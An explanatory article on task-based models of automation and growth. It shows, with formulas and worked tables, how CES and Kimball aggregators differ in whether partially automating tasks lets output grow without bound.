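# Kimball aggregators and whether automating only some tasks can sustain unbounded growth

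## Tasks, automation and the case of constant substitutability

Economists who study automation usually describe production as many tasks, some that machines can do and some that only people can do. Suppose machines do nine tasks in ten and people do the tenth, and the stock of machines keeps growing while the number of people stays the same. Must output stop growing? Forecasts of AI's economic effects depend heavily on the answer, since people may keep doing some tasks for a long time, whether because machines cannot do them, the law forbids automating them, or customers prefer a person.

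Whether automating only some tasks can sustain unbounded growth depends on the aggregator, the function that converts the amounts of all the tasks into total output. The usual aggregator has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), meaning that one task replaces another equally easily at every mix of tasks. Under CES, with the values that growth economists mostly use, output stops growing, though sometimes only at a very high level. A Kimball aggregator, named after the economist Miles Kimball, lets the ease of substitution vary with the mix, which may remove this ceiling.

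### Tasks, capital and labour

A task is one of the activities that combine to make output. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) uses the smartphone as an example. Its tasks include designing the phone, making the microchip, battery, camera and screen, assembling the parts, checking quality, keeping inventory, advertising and shipping. Either craft workers or robots can do the assembly. The paper uses "automation" to mean that equipment or software takes over a task that people used to do. Giving the same worker a better drill makes drilling cheaper but doesn't automate it.

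All the tasks are done by two inputs, labour and capital. Labour (L) is the work of people. Capital (K) is machines, buildings, computers and anything else an economy has built for production. The important difference here is that an economy can turn part of this year's output into more capital next year, but not into more people.

The models below also assume constant returns to scale, so doubling every task doubles output. A bakery that opens a second shop with the same ovens and as many staff bakes twice the bread. Doubling capital alone can therefore at most double output. How close output comes to doubling depends on how well the machines' tasks can substitute for the people's tasks.

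The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. Suppose a bakery has two tasks, baking and serving, and serving becomes one percent more expensive relative to baking. The elasticity is the percentage by which the bakery then lowers its ratio of serving to baking. If σ is 0.5, the bakery cuts the ratio by half a percent, less than the price rise, so serving takes up a larger share of the budget. Tasks with σ below 1 are called gross complements, and when one becomes scarcer, its share of income grows. If σ is 2, the bakery cuts the ratio by two percent and serving's share of the budget shrinks. Tasks with σ above 1 are called gross substitutes. At σ = 1, the shares do not change.

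A set of tasks is essential if output is zero without it, whatever the amounts of the other tasks. Baking is essential to a bakery, unlike gift-wrapping, because no number of shop assistants can sell bread that nobody has baked. "Essential" does not mean quite the same as "complementary", as the case of σ = 1 will show.

Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish substitution within a task from substitution across the economy. A robot may replace a worker perfectly in assembly, but capital and labour remain imperfect substitutes across the economy because they specialise in different tasks. Machines can therefore replace people completely in nine tasks out of ten and still be gross complements to them overall.

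### The task model

Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, trace the idea of building output from tasks that either workers or machines perform to a 1961 paper by the economist David Champernowne. Growth economists took up the version in Zeira (1998), *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, which studies innovations that reduce the labour a product needs but raise the capital it needs. Zeira found that producers adopt such innovations only in countries with high productivity, because workers are cheaper where wages are low. Adoption then widens the productivity gap between countries.

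Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, restate Zeira's model in its simplest form. Output is a product of task amounts, each raised to a fixed power, which is the Cobb-Douglas form and amounts to setting σ = 1. One unit of labour makes one unit of a task, and once a task is automated one unit of capital does as well. The whole economy then reduces to

Y = A · K^α · L^(1 − α),

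where A is general productivity and α is the combined weight of the automated tasks. With a constant rate of investment, output per person grows in the long run at g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of A. If g is one percent a year, an economy with α = 1/3 grows at 1.5 percent and an economy with α = 0.9 grows at 10 percent. Capital makes output, part of the output becomes capital, and the larger the share of tasks that capital can do, the less of the gain leaks away at each round.

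The historical record is against this prediction. Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries, so if it were right, the growth rate and capital's share of income should both have risen throughout. In the United States, both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Nakamura and Zeira acknowledge this problem with the 1998 model, in which labour's share of income falls to zero in the long run, and fix it by letting new tasks for people appear continually. Aghion and colleagues fix it by making tasks gross complements.

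The two repairs are hard to combine. Nakamura and Zeira show that producers in their model will take up every new task only if σ is above 1. When tasks are gross complements (σ below 1), each new task is another input that can be scarce, and Jones and Tonetti (2026) observe in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that adding tasks could then easily reduce output. They instead treat the list of tasks as fixed and count new ways of doing old tasks as progress.

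Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, whose review of the subject they revised in September 2025, give a compact version of the model with complements. Number the tasks from 0 to 1 and write x for the amount of each. Output is

Y = (∫ x^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The formula raises the amount of each task to the power ρ, averages the results over all tasks, and raises that average to the power 1/ρ. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so scarce tasks limit output. For example, when σ = 0.5, ρ = −1 and output is the reciprocal of an average of reciprocals. A task in enormous supply adds almost nothing to that average, while a task in tiny supply adds a huge amount and pushes output towards zero.

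Next, let capital be able to do a share b of the tasks, the automated share, while only people can do the remaining 1 − b, the manual tasks. On an automated task one unit of capital and one unit of labour are interchangeable. All tasks enter the formula in the same way, so an efficient economy spreads its capital evenly over the automated tasks and its labour evenly over the manual ones. Each automated task gets K/b and each manual task gets L/(1 − b). Putting these amounts into the formula gives

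Y = [ b · (K/b)^ρ + (1 − b) · (L/(1 − b))^ρ ]^(1/ρ).

The one condition is that capital per automated task must be at least as large as labour per manual task, or K/b ≥ L/(1 − b). If capital is scarcer than that, it is efficient to keep some workers on tasks that machines could do. Every task then receives the same amount of input and output is K + L, so automating further tasks adds nothing until there is more capital, including machines to run the software. In an illustration with σ = 0.5 from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), automating every task doubles output when capital and labour are equal, but raises it elevenfold when there is ten times as much capital as labour.

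### What happens as capital becomes abundant

The opening question is now whether Y grows without bound when K does, if the automated share b, the amount of labour L and the productivity of both inputs stay constant. The answer depends only on σ.

Take σ below 1. Since ρ is negative, K^ρ shrinks towards zero as K grows, and capital's term drops out of the formula. What remains is

Y → L · (1 − b)^((1 − ρ)/ρ).

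No amount of capital can raise output above this level. The exponent (1 − ρ)/ρ equals −1/(1 − σ). At σ = 0.6 it is −2.5, so the ceiling is about 5.7 L with half the tasks automated and about 316 L with nine tenths automated. L is also what the economy would produce if people did every task, so these multiples compare output with unlimited machines to output with none.

The figure of 316 is the product of two factors. When machines take over nine tasks in ten, the same workforce concentrates on the remaining tenth, so each manual task gets ten times as much labour. This gives a factor of 10. The other factor, about 32, comes from the abundance of everything else, which only partly makes up for the scarcity of manual work. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks in such a model "weak links". In their example, if a finite number of tasks are combined with σ below 1 and the amount of every task but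 one is infinite, output equals the amount of the remaining task.

How binding the ceiling is depends very much on σ. The entries below are multiples of L.

| σ | Half of tasks automated | Nine tenths | Ninety-nine hundredths |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.6 | 5.7 | 316 | 100,000 |
| 0.8 | 32 | 100,000 | 10 billion |

The top row is the Leontief case, in which tasks combine in fixed proportions and the only gain comes from moving people onto fewer tasks. In the bottom row, the ceiling is too high to matter in practice, since other limits would stop an economy long before it had multiplied its output by 100,000. Output has a ceiling if and only if σ is below 1, and how far σ is below 1 determines whether that ceiling is low enough to matter.

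When σ = 1, which is Zeira's case, output grows as a power of capital, K^b, where b is the share of tasks automated. With nine tenths of tasks automated, each doubling of capital raises output by 87 percent. Output has no ceiling, although each additional machine adds less than the one before. The manual tasks are still essential, because output is zero without labour, so a task can be indispensable without capping output.

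With σ above 1, ρ is positive and capital's term comes to dominate as K grows. Output approaches b^((1 − ρ)/ρ) times K, so in the limit doubling capital doubles output. At σ = 2 the factor is b. This holds even if machines can do only one task in a hundred, because when tasks are gross substitutes, the economy can produce with very little of what people provide. Growiec and Muck (2019) write in *Isoelastic Elasticity of Substitution Production Functions* that neither input is then essential, and that capital accumulation alone can drive perpetual growth if other conditions are favourable.

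These worked figures compare output across the cases, with nine tenths of tasks automated and one unit of labour throughout.

| Capital per unit of labour | σ = 0.6 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 67 | 87 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 193 | 694 | 919 |
| 10,000 | 280 | 5,510 | 9,060 |
| 1,000,000 | 314 | 348,000 | 901,000 |

At ten units of capital the three economies are practically indistinguishable, and they diverge only as capital accumulates. The capped economy approaches its cap very slowly, needing about 540 units of capital per unit of labour to get halfway.

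Most work on automation takes σ to be below 1. Trammell and Korinek read the evidence as showing that capital and labour are today gross complements, or at most on the border. Aghion and colleagues, discussing research as a task-based activity, offer a theoretical reason. If σ were above 1, ordinary capital accumulation would make growth explode even without automation, and growth has not exploded. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) supports the CES form itself, deriving it with σ below 1 for the whole economy from firms that each combine their inputs in fixed proportions. Although no single firm in that model can swap one kind of labour for another, the economy can, because firms with different needs expand and contract. CES is thus more than a convenience, and reasonably describes an economy near its present mix of inputs.

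On the usual assumptions, then, output must stop growing if the only change is more capital. But people may also get better at the manual tasks, which would raise the limit on output. Trammell and Korinek note that technology which makes labour more productive, advancing at about two percent a year, has sustained growth in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution.

### A large gain in level

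A ceiling of 316 times the starting point is weak grounds for pessimism, and some economists have used the same calculation to show how much output could grow. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, start with an economy that spreads a fixed stock of inputs evenly over all its tasks. AI then makes most tasks so cheap that their supply is effectively infinite, and the original inputs move to the fraction f of tasks that AI cannot do cheaply. Output rises by a factor of f^((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is the ceiling formula with f in place of 1 − b. If a tenth of the tasks stay manual and ρ = −1, output rises 100-fold.

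Growth theorists call this a level effect. Output rises to a much higher level and stays there, whereas a growth effect changes how fast output rises, permanently or at least for a very long time. A 100-fold gain is still important. It means growth of 58 percent a year if spread over ten years, or less than 5 percent a year if spread over a century. Erdil and Besiroglu count growth as explosive when world output exceeds its previous peak by 30 percent within a year, and a 100-fold rise would sustain that pace for about seventeen years. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, a forum post about a related family of models, similarly concludes that the task with the slowest productivity growth sets the long-run rate, but that partial automation can still bring a temporary burst of growth.

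The 100-fold gain is weaker evidence than its size suggests, as Erdil and Besiroglu admit. The formula assumes unlimited input on every automated task. If AI contributes only nine times the input that a task already receives, output rises at most tenfold, even with no manual tasks left. No one has good information about f, either. Nothing in the calculation justifies choosing a tenth over a quarter, and at ρ = −1 a quarter would cut the gain from 100-fold to 16-fold. The rise might also take a long time. Erdil and Besiroglu rank this argument below their others for explosive growth, and use it mainly to show that bottlenecks alone do not rule out such growth.

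The figure is also hard to apply to any actual economy, because the formula starts from an economy that has automated nothing, and existing economies have already automated a great deal. An economy with σ = 0.6 that had already automated half its tasks, and had all the capital it could use, would be at 5.7 L. Automating nine tenths of its tasks would raise its ceiling to 316 L, a 56-fold gain. That is still enormous, but it is smaller than the headline figure because past automation has already delivered part of the gain.

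### Growth from ever-widening automation

Everything so far holds the automated share of tasks fixed. If that share keeps rising, so does the ceiling, and growth can continue indefinitely even though tasks are gross complements and some always remain for people to do.

If machines take over half of the tasks that people still do, each remaining manual task gets twice the labour. Capital has to cover more tasks, but this has little effect when capital is plentiful. At σ = 0.6, each halving of the manual share multiplies the ceiling by 5.7, whether the share falls from a half to a quarter or from two percent to one.

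Equal proportional cuts in the manual share therefore bring equal proportional gains in output. If machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining manual tasks every year, the ceiling grows exponentially at the rate θ/(1 − σ), and output follows it. With σ = 0.6, growth of two percent a year requires automating 0.8 percent of the remaining tasks each year. At that pace the manual share halves about every 87 years.

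Aghion and colleagues, who worked out this case, point out that with σ below 1, automation acts like an improvement in labour rather than in capital. This surprises most people at first, since automation lets machines do more. But it also spreads a given stock of machines more thinly over more tasks and concentrates a given workforce on fewer, which makes each worker more effective. In their simulation, the economy starts with no automation and then automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, at a pace that raises the effectiveness of labour by two percent a year. Growth becomes steady, and capital's share of income rises from zero to about one third and stays there. People therefore go on earning about two thirds of all income while doing a vanishing fraction of the tasks. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described a similar pattern, in which industries with fast-rising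 productivity tend to shrink as a share of the economy while slow-improving ones come to dominate it.

Capital can keep up with this process because it grows at the same rate as output, θ/(1 − σ), which is faster than θ, the rate at which labour per manual task rises. But if automation far outpaces saving, machines become the scarce input and output is proportional to capital. Aghion and colleagues credit Restrepo with this observation.

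Steady growth in their example also requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress, which they regard as a shortcoming. Machines also improve after they are adopted, as tractors have since replacing horses. Jones and Liu (2022), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, add improvements in machines to the model and find a "tug of war" between the two kinds of progress when σ is below 1. Improving the machines on tasks already automated makes the output of those tasks cheap and lowers capital's share of income, while automating new tasks raises it. These effects can offset each other and leave growth balanced.

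The models mostly assume that the automated share keeps rising. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) is a partial exception, since automation there results from the accumulation of data. As long as σ stays below a threshold that depends on how fast the returns to data diminish, the automated share approaches 1 from any initial stock of data. Capital's share of income also approaches 1, compared with one third in the earlier simulation, so a steadily rising automated share does not by itself determine how income is divided. Jones and Tonetti estimate that freezing the set of automated tasks in 1950 would have eliminated 87 percent of the later growth in American business productivity, though they had to rely on a chatbot's research to date the automation of each task.

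Trammell and Korinek question whether such trends can be extrapolated, because the list of tasks is not fixed. Web developers and data scientists do work that would have been inconceivable a century ago. If new manual tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, the manual share does not shrink, however many tasks are automated. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this can continue forever, because people have a finite set of abilities, and machines that matched all of them could do the new tasks too.

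Under CES with σ below 1, output levels off if automation stops at 90 or even 99 percent of tasks, unless some other kind of progress sustains growth. Without such progress, growth continues only if the automated share keeps rising or reaches 100 percent. Once every task is automated, capital is a perfect substitute for labour, and Trammell and Korinek show that capital accumulation alone then drives exponential growth, as long as saving exceeds depreciation.

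### One number for today and for the limit

All of these results depend on σ. Under CES, σ measures how producers respond to a small change in the price of one task at the present mix of tasks. It also determines whether output has a ceiling in an economy with a million times as much capital per worker. CES links these two separate matters by assuming that σ is the same at every mix.

Production does not logically require that connection. Growiec and Muck ask what follows if σ is above 1 at some combinations of inputs and below 1 at others. The combinations that matter for growth are those an economy reaches when capital is abundant. In *The Elasticity of Substitution as an Engine of Growth*, Palivos and Karagiannis (2010) prove that if σ eventually rises above 1 and stays above it in the limit, the return to an additional unit of capital never falls below some positive floor, and growth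 without bound can result. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it does not restrict the current value of σ.

Suppose σ is 0.6 at ten units of capital per worker and 2 at ten thousand. A statistician who studied this economy at ten units would correctly find gross complements. Using CES, they would then calculate a ceiling of 316 L, but only because CES assumes that σ stays at 0.6 for mixes of tasks that nobody has observed.

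## What a Kimball aggregator is

A Kimball aggregator drops the assumption that σ is the same at every mix of tasks, and keeps constant returns to scale. It defines output indirectly. Divide the amount x of each task by total output Y to get the task's relative quantity, z = x/Y. Then apply a function Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), the same for every task, to each relative quantity. Output is the value of Y at which the average of the results over all tasks equals 1:

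∫ Υ(x/Y) di = 1.

The function Υ has to be increasing, so that more of any task raises output, and concave, so that each further unit of a task adds less than the one before.

### Solving for output

The running example will be

Υ(z) = (1 + c)z/(c + z), with c = 0.2.

This function is 0 at z = 0, is 1 at z = 1, and levels off at 1.2 as z becomes very large. If the economy does the same amount of every task, output equals that amount.

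Because Y appears inside the average, one usually has to search for it. Suppose the economy does 4 units of half its tasks and 1 unit of the other half. If Y were 2, the relative quantities would be 2 and 0.5, Υ would be 1.09 and 0.86, and the average would be 0.97. That is below 1, so 2 is too high. At Y = 1.5 the average is 1.02, so 1.5 is too low. The answer is about 1.71. Only one value of Y works, because a lower Y raises every relative quantity and therefore the average.

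This definition implies constant returns to scale. If every x doubles and Y doubles too, each x/Y is unchanged, so the average is still 1.

CES writes Y as a formula in the task amounts alone, which is simpler than the Kimball aggregator's implicit definition. But Matsuyama (2022) explains in *Non-CES Aggregators* that if output depends only on a sum with one separate term for each task, it can have constant returns only under CES. Economists call this result Bergson's law. Letting σ vary therefore requires giving up constant returns, giving up the separate terms, or putting Y inside each term, as the Kimball aggregator does. Some economists consider such implicit definitions illegitimate. Matsuyama replies that mathematicians define the logarithm in a similar way, as the inverse of the exponential function.

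CES is the special case Υ(z) = 1 + (z^ρ − 1)/ρ. The average of this function equals 1 exactly when the average of (x/Y)^ρ equals 1. Multiplying both sides by Y^ρ and raising them to the power 1/ρ gives Y = (∫ x^ρ di)^(1/ρ), the formula in Trammell and Korinek. Cobb-Douglas is the case Υ(z) = 1 + ln z, where the logarithm of output is the average of the logarithms of the tasks. For most other functions, Y cannot be factored out of the average.

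A Kimball aggregator can give almost the same output as CES. With 4 units of each task in one half and 1 unit of each task in the other, output is 1.713 under CES with σ = 0.6 and 1.708 in the running example.

### Prices and the elasticity of substitution

Suppose a firm buys tasks at given prices and wants to produce a given output as cheaply as possible. An extra unit of a task raises the average in proportion to Υ′(z), the slope of Υ at that task's relative quantity. If a dollar spent on one task raised the average by more than a dollar spent on another, the firm could save money by shifting its spending. At the lowest cost no such saving remains, so the ratio of Υ′(z) to price is the same for every task. Prices are therefore proportional to Υ′(z). Measured in units of output, the price of a task is

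p = Υ′(z)/D, where D = ∫ zΥ′(z) di.

Dividing by D makes the payments to all tasks add up to total output. D is common to all tasks, so it cancels in the ratio of any two tasks' prices, but it changes with the overall mix of tasks. Because Υ is concave, its slope is steeper at low z, so scarce tasks cost more.

The elasticity of substitution follows from how fast the slope changes:

σ(z) = −Υ′(z)/(zΥ″(z)).

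Here Υ″ is the rate at which the slope changes, and it is negative. When z rises by one percent, the price falls by −zΥ″(z)/Υ′(z) percent. The reciprocal of that fraction is the percentage by which firms cut a task when its price rises by one percent. Each task is a tiny part of the economy, so a change in one price leaves Y and the amounts of other tasks almost unchanged. The ratio of this task to any other therefore falls by the same percentage, which is the elasticity of substitution as defined for the bakery. For the CES function the formula gives the same σ at every z, and for Cobb-Douglas it gives 1.

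In the running example,

σ(z) = (c + z)/(2z).

When all tasks are equal, z is 1 and σ is 0.6. σ falls towards 0.5 as a task becomes abundant relative to output, and rises without limit as it becomes scarce, passing 1 when the task falls to one fifth of output (z = c). The next table compares tasks within one economy, scaled so that a task at z = 1 has a price of 1 and spending of 1. It also shows CES with σ = 0.6 for comparison.

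| Relative quantity z | σ in the example | Price in the example | Price under CES | Spending in the example | Spending under CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 9 | 15 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 16 | 46 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 10.5 | 33 | 2,154 | 0.33 | 22 |

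The two aggregators are nearly the same when the quantity of a task is between half and twice the ordinary amount, but they differ when the task is very scarce. Under CES, spending on a task keeps rising as the task becomes scarcer. In the Kimball example, spending rises as z falls to 0.2, then declines as z falls further. At z = 0.01, the task's price is 33 times that of an ordinary task, but spending on it is only a third as high.

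The price in the example also has an upper limit. The slope Υ′(z) is 1/6 at z = 1 and 6 at z = 0, so no buyer will pay more than 36 times the price of an ordinary task. Economists call this limit, where demand falls to zero, the choke price. A Kimball aggregator has one whenever Υ′(0) is finite. CES never has one because its slope grows without limit as z approaches zero, so firms buy a little of every task at any price.

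### What such a task might be

Decorating cakes by hand could be a task of this kind. Customers expect a decorated cake, and a bakery can't make up for missing decoration by baking more sponge. If decorators' pay rises a little, the bakery cuts back slightly on decoration but spends a larger share of its budget on it, which is the ordinary case of gross complements.

Suppose decorators become much scarcer. The bakery keeps them for wedding cakes and develops recipes that look good plain. Once it has those recipes, a further rise in decorators' pay leads it to cut decoration quickly, so σ is above 1 and their share of the budget shrinks. When decorating reaches 36 times its ordinary price, the bakery sells only plain cakes, which customers like less but still buy. The bakery has learned to produce with less of the task, whereas under automation a machine would take over the decorating.

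It is just as easy to imagine σ falling as a task becomes scarcer, so that substitution becomes harder. A bakery short of decorators gives up the least important decoration first, and what remains may be wedding cakes, for which customers will pay almost anything. The definition of a Kimball aggregator permits this too, since it requires only that Υ be increasing and concave. That σ rises with scarcity is a further assumption about the shape of Υ, and it needs its own evidence.

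Some tasks are harder to give up than others, such as baking compared with decorating. A Kimball aggregator doesn't capture this difference because it applies the same Υ to every task.

### Origin in models of sticky prices

The aggregator comes from research on why prices adjust slowly. In *The Quantitative Analytics of the Basic Neomonetarist Model*, Kimball (1995) modeled an economy with imperfectly flexible prices and included a "new, flexible formalization of imperfect competition". In such models, x is the amount of one firm's product sold and Y is the total bundle customers buy.

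Macroeconomists wanted to understand why a rise in spending, for example after a central bank expands the money supply, can affect output for some time before prices catch up. CES makes this hard to explain. Under CES, a firm facing demand with elasticity σ earns most by charging σ/(σ − 1) times its cost. If σ is 6, a product that costs 100 to make sells for 120. If the cost rises by 5% to 105, the firm also raises its price by 5%, to 126. It does so even if its competitors still charge 120, because its markup does not depend on their prices.

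Suppose instead that demand becomes more elastic as a product becomes more expensive than its rivals, so a firm loses customers faster the further it raises its price above theirs. If σ has risen to about 7.1 by the time the firm's price reaches 122, its best markup has fallen from 20 to about 16 percent, and it will not raise its price above 122. Firms that set their prices later face competitors charging 122, so they also limit their increases. The general price level then rises slowly, even though each firm can choose any price when its turn comes. Economists call this real rigidity, and Kimball studied what determines it and how fast prices adjust.

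In a model of firms with market power, σ must be above 1 for every product because, as Matsuyama explains, a firm's revenue must rise when it sells more. If σ were below 1, the firm could collect more money by selling less, so it would keep raising its price until σ exceeded 1. In the task model, buyers and sellers take prices as given, so nothing rules out σ = 0.6 at the ordinary mix. In both uses, σ rises with scarcity. But evidence for this among rival brands is weak evidence for it among tasks, because customers can usually switch brands more easily than a firm can rearrange its work.

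### Nested and non-homothetic CES

Economists have other ways of relaxing CES. The most common is nested CES, which sorts the tasks into groups, combines the tasks within each group using that group's own σ, and combines the groups using another σ. One well-known model puts capital and skilled workers in one group and leaves unskilled workers outside it. In this model, the price of machines affects how many skilled workers firms want for each unskilled one, which it cannot do under plain CES.

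Matsuyama objects that all the flexibility of nested CES comes from how the economist sorts the inputs into groups. Within each group, σ is the same for every pair of inputs and at every mix. Under nested CES, the ease of substitution between tasks depends on which tasks they are, whereas under a Kimball aggregator it depends on how scarce they are. If an economist put machines' tasks and people's tasks in one group with σ = 2, people would be dispensable within that group once machines were abundant, but the two sets of tasks would also be easy to substitute today, contrary to most of the evidence.

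Non-homothetic CES makes the weight of each good, and sometimes σ itself, depend on how rich the economy is. Plain CES is homothetic, meaning that proportions do not depend on scale, so a household that became twice as rich would buy twice as much of everything if prices stayed the same. Economists use the non-homothetic version to explain why industries rise and decline as countries develop. In Matsuyama's example, air conditioners and smartphones are luxuries for the poor and necessities for most other people.

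At any given level of income, though, non-homothetic CES has a single σ for every mix of goods. With a Kimball aggregator, doubling every task leaves all relative prices and elasticities unchanged, and σ changes only when a task becomes scarcer or more abundant relative to output. If an economy accumulates machines while its workforce stays constant, it becomes richer and its human tasks become scarcer relative to output. A rise in σ over time in such an economy would therefore not be enough to show which aggregator was right.

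### Essential tasks and gross complements

Under CES, σ alone determines whether a task is a gross complement and whether it is essential. Matsuyama and Ushchev (2017) point out in *Beyond CES* that gross complements are always essential under CES and gross substitutes never are. CES also cannot describe an economy in which only some inputs are essential.

The shape of Υ explains the link. Under CES with σ below 1, Υ falls without limit as z approaches zero but has a ceiling as z grows. If a share of the tasks is missing, no amount of the others can bring the average back to 1. With σ above 1, Υ has a floor and no ceiling, so enough of the other tasks can always make up for the missing ones. The result depends only on how Υ behaves at the two extremes. Unlike any CES function, the running example has both a floor, at 0, and a ceiling, at 1.2.

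Matsuyama and Ushchev describe three classes of aggregator that have constant returns and include CES as a special case. With more than two inputs, the classes share only CES. The Kimball aggregator belongs to the class with "homothetic direct implicit additivity". It is homothetic because it has constant returns, direct because it works with quantities, implicit because Y appears inside the terms, and additive because each task has its own term. The economist Giora Hanoch introduced implicit additivity in 1975. The full class allows a different function for each input, while Kimball's version uses the same function for every good in a continuous range.

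A second class, with indirect implicit additivity, puts a similar condition on prices instead of quantities. In the third class, the share of spending on each input depends only on its price relative to a single average of all prices. Matsuyama and Ushchev recommend trying the third class first because it is the easiest to solve, but it cannot represent abundant machine tasks with σ below 1 alongside scarce human tasks with σ above 1, because gross complements and gross substitutes cannot coexist in it. And if all inputs in this class are gross complements at every price, all of them are essential.

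Kimball's class can describe that economy, because a task in it may switch from gross complement to gross substitute as its relative quantity changes. Matsuyama states this for the whole class but says in a note that Kimball's usual form, with an increasing and concave function whose terms add up to 1, makes all goods gross substitutes. That is too strong, because the running example has this form and its σ is 0.6 when all tasks are equal.

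Matsuyama also shows that an input's weight can determine whether it is essential. In a version of his example, three inputs have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and Υ ranges from 0 to 2. The weighted average of Υ must again equal 1. Without the largest input, the other two can contribute at most 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so output is zero. Without the middle one, the others can contribute up to 1.4, which is enough. The first input is therefore essential and the other two are not, although all three have the same Υ. This holds for almost any elasticities at ordinary quantities, because the calculation uses only the floor and ceiling of Υ.

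Some goods can also be essential even when all goods are gross substitutes. Matsuyama and Ushchev construct an example by mixing CES and Cobb-Douglas, and apply it to a country that imports goods it cannot make itself, such as fuel or medical supplies. If the Cobb-Douglas part is small, the country's trade looks almost exactly like CES with σ above 1. An economist who assumed CES would calculate a modest loss from ending all trade, when the true loss would be unlimited.

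For automation, a CES assumption could mislead in the other direction. In the running example, a measured σ of 0.6 is consistent with an economy that can do without a small set of tasks but not a large one, which is why the automated share can have a threshold.

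## When automating some tasks lets output grow without limit

Suppose again that machines do a share b of the tasks and people do the rest. As under CES, an efficient economy spreads its capital evenly over the automated tasks and its labour evenly over the manual ones. Let k be the amount of each automated task, K/b, and l the amount of each manual task, L/(1 − b), with k at least as large as l. The definition of a Kimball aggregator then becomes

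bΥ(k/Y) + (1 − b)Υ(l/Y) = 1.

Suppose k grows without limit while b and l stay the same. A larger k raises the first term, so Y has to rise until the two terms add up to 1 again. Then k/Y grows without limit if Y eventually levels off, and l/Y shrinks to zero if it doesn't. The outcome therefore depends on how Υ behaves at its two ends, not on the elasticity at ordinary quantities. Υ(∞) is the value Υ approaches as a task becomes extremely abundant relative to output, and Υ(0) is the value it approaches as a task becomes extremely scarce.

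### Three cases

If Υ has no upper limit, so that Υ(∞) is infinite, output grows without bound as k grows, at any automated share above zero. Suppose instead that output never exceeded some level M. Then k/Y would be at least k/M, so the first term would grow without limit. The second term could not offset this, because it would never fall below (1 − b)Υ(l/M). The two terms would eventually add up to more than 1, so no such M exists. This case includes CES with σ of 1 or more.

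Other functions have an upper limit but no lower one, so that Υ(∞) is finite and Υ(0) is minus infinity. If output grew forever, l/Y would go to zero and the second term would fall without limit, while the first could never exceed bΥ(∞). Again the terms could not add up to 1. Output therefore has a ceiling at every automated share below 1, and at the ceiling

bΥ(∞) + (1 − b)Υ(l/Y) = 1.

Output is bounded under CES with σ below 1. At σ = 0.6, Υ(∞) is 2.5, and with half the tasks automated the equation gives a ceiling of Y = 2.83 l. Since l is 2L, this is the 5.7 L in the earlier table. Output is also bounded in Trammell and Korinek's task model, because it keeps ρ negative, and with the "weak links" of Jones and Tonetti.

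The remaining possibility is that both limits are finite. As capital becomes abundant and manual tasks become negligible relative to output, the two terms approach bΥ(∞) + (1 − b)Υ(0). If this sum is below 1, output cannot grow forever, because the terms would end up adding to less than 1. If the sum is 1 or more, output cannot level off. At any finite level of output l/Y would still be above zero, so the terms would end up adding to more than 1. The dividing line is the threshold share

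b* = (Υ(1) − Υ(0)) / (Υ(∞) − Υ(0)),

where Υ(1) = 1, because one unit of every task makes one unit of output.

The condition for unbounded output is easier to interpret in another form:

b × [Υ(∞) − Υ(1)] ≥ (1 − b) × [Υ(1) − Υ(0)].

The left side is the most the average can gain when the automated tasks go from ordinary to limitless amounts, and the right side is the most it can lose when the manual tasks go from ordinary amounts to almost nothing. Output can grow without limit if the gain covers the loss.

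### The running example

The running example, Υ(z) = 1.2z/(0.2 + z), rises from 0 toward 1.2 and equals 1 at z = 1. An automated task can therefore contribute at most 0.2 above 1, and a manual task can fall at most 1 below it. It takes five automated tasks to offset one manual task, so the threshold is five sixths of tasks, or 0.833.

With nine tenths of tasks automated, the economy is above the threshold. As l/Y goes to zero, the second term vanishes, so the first must approach 1. Υ(k/Y) therefore approaches 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and k/Y approaches 2.5. Output approaches 0.4k and keeps rising with capital. More generally, output approaches (6b − 5)k for any automated share b above the threshold. With 85 percent of tasks automated, it approaches only 0.1k, so each machine adds little just above the threshold.

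With half the tasks automated, the economy is below the threshold. The automated tasks can contribute at most 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, so the manual tasks must contribute the other 0.4. This requires Υ(l/Y) = 0.8, and therefore l/Y = 0.4. Output stops at 2.5 l, which is 5 L. In general, the ceiling is l/(1 − 1.2b).

At exactly five sixths, output still grows without limit, but more slowly than capital. Output approaches √(5kl), so capital has to quadruple for output to double.

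CES with σ = 0.6 has the same elasticity when all tasks are equal. The next table compares the two ceilings, in multiples of L.

| Automated share | Ceiling under CES | Ceiling in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 21 |
| 0.8 | 56 | 125 |
| 0.82 | 73 | 347 |
| 0.9 | 316 | none |

When half the tasks are automated, output has a lower ceiling in the Kimball economy than in the CES economy because the automated tasks reach their upper limit slightly sooner. The Kimball economy can more easily make do with less manual work, but this outweighs the earlier limit only when a larger share of tasks is automated.

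With nine tenths automated and one unit of labour, output rises with capital as follows.

| Capital per unit of labour | Output under CES | Output in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 67 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 193 | 509 |
| 10,000 | 280 | 4,520 |
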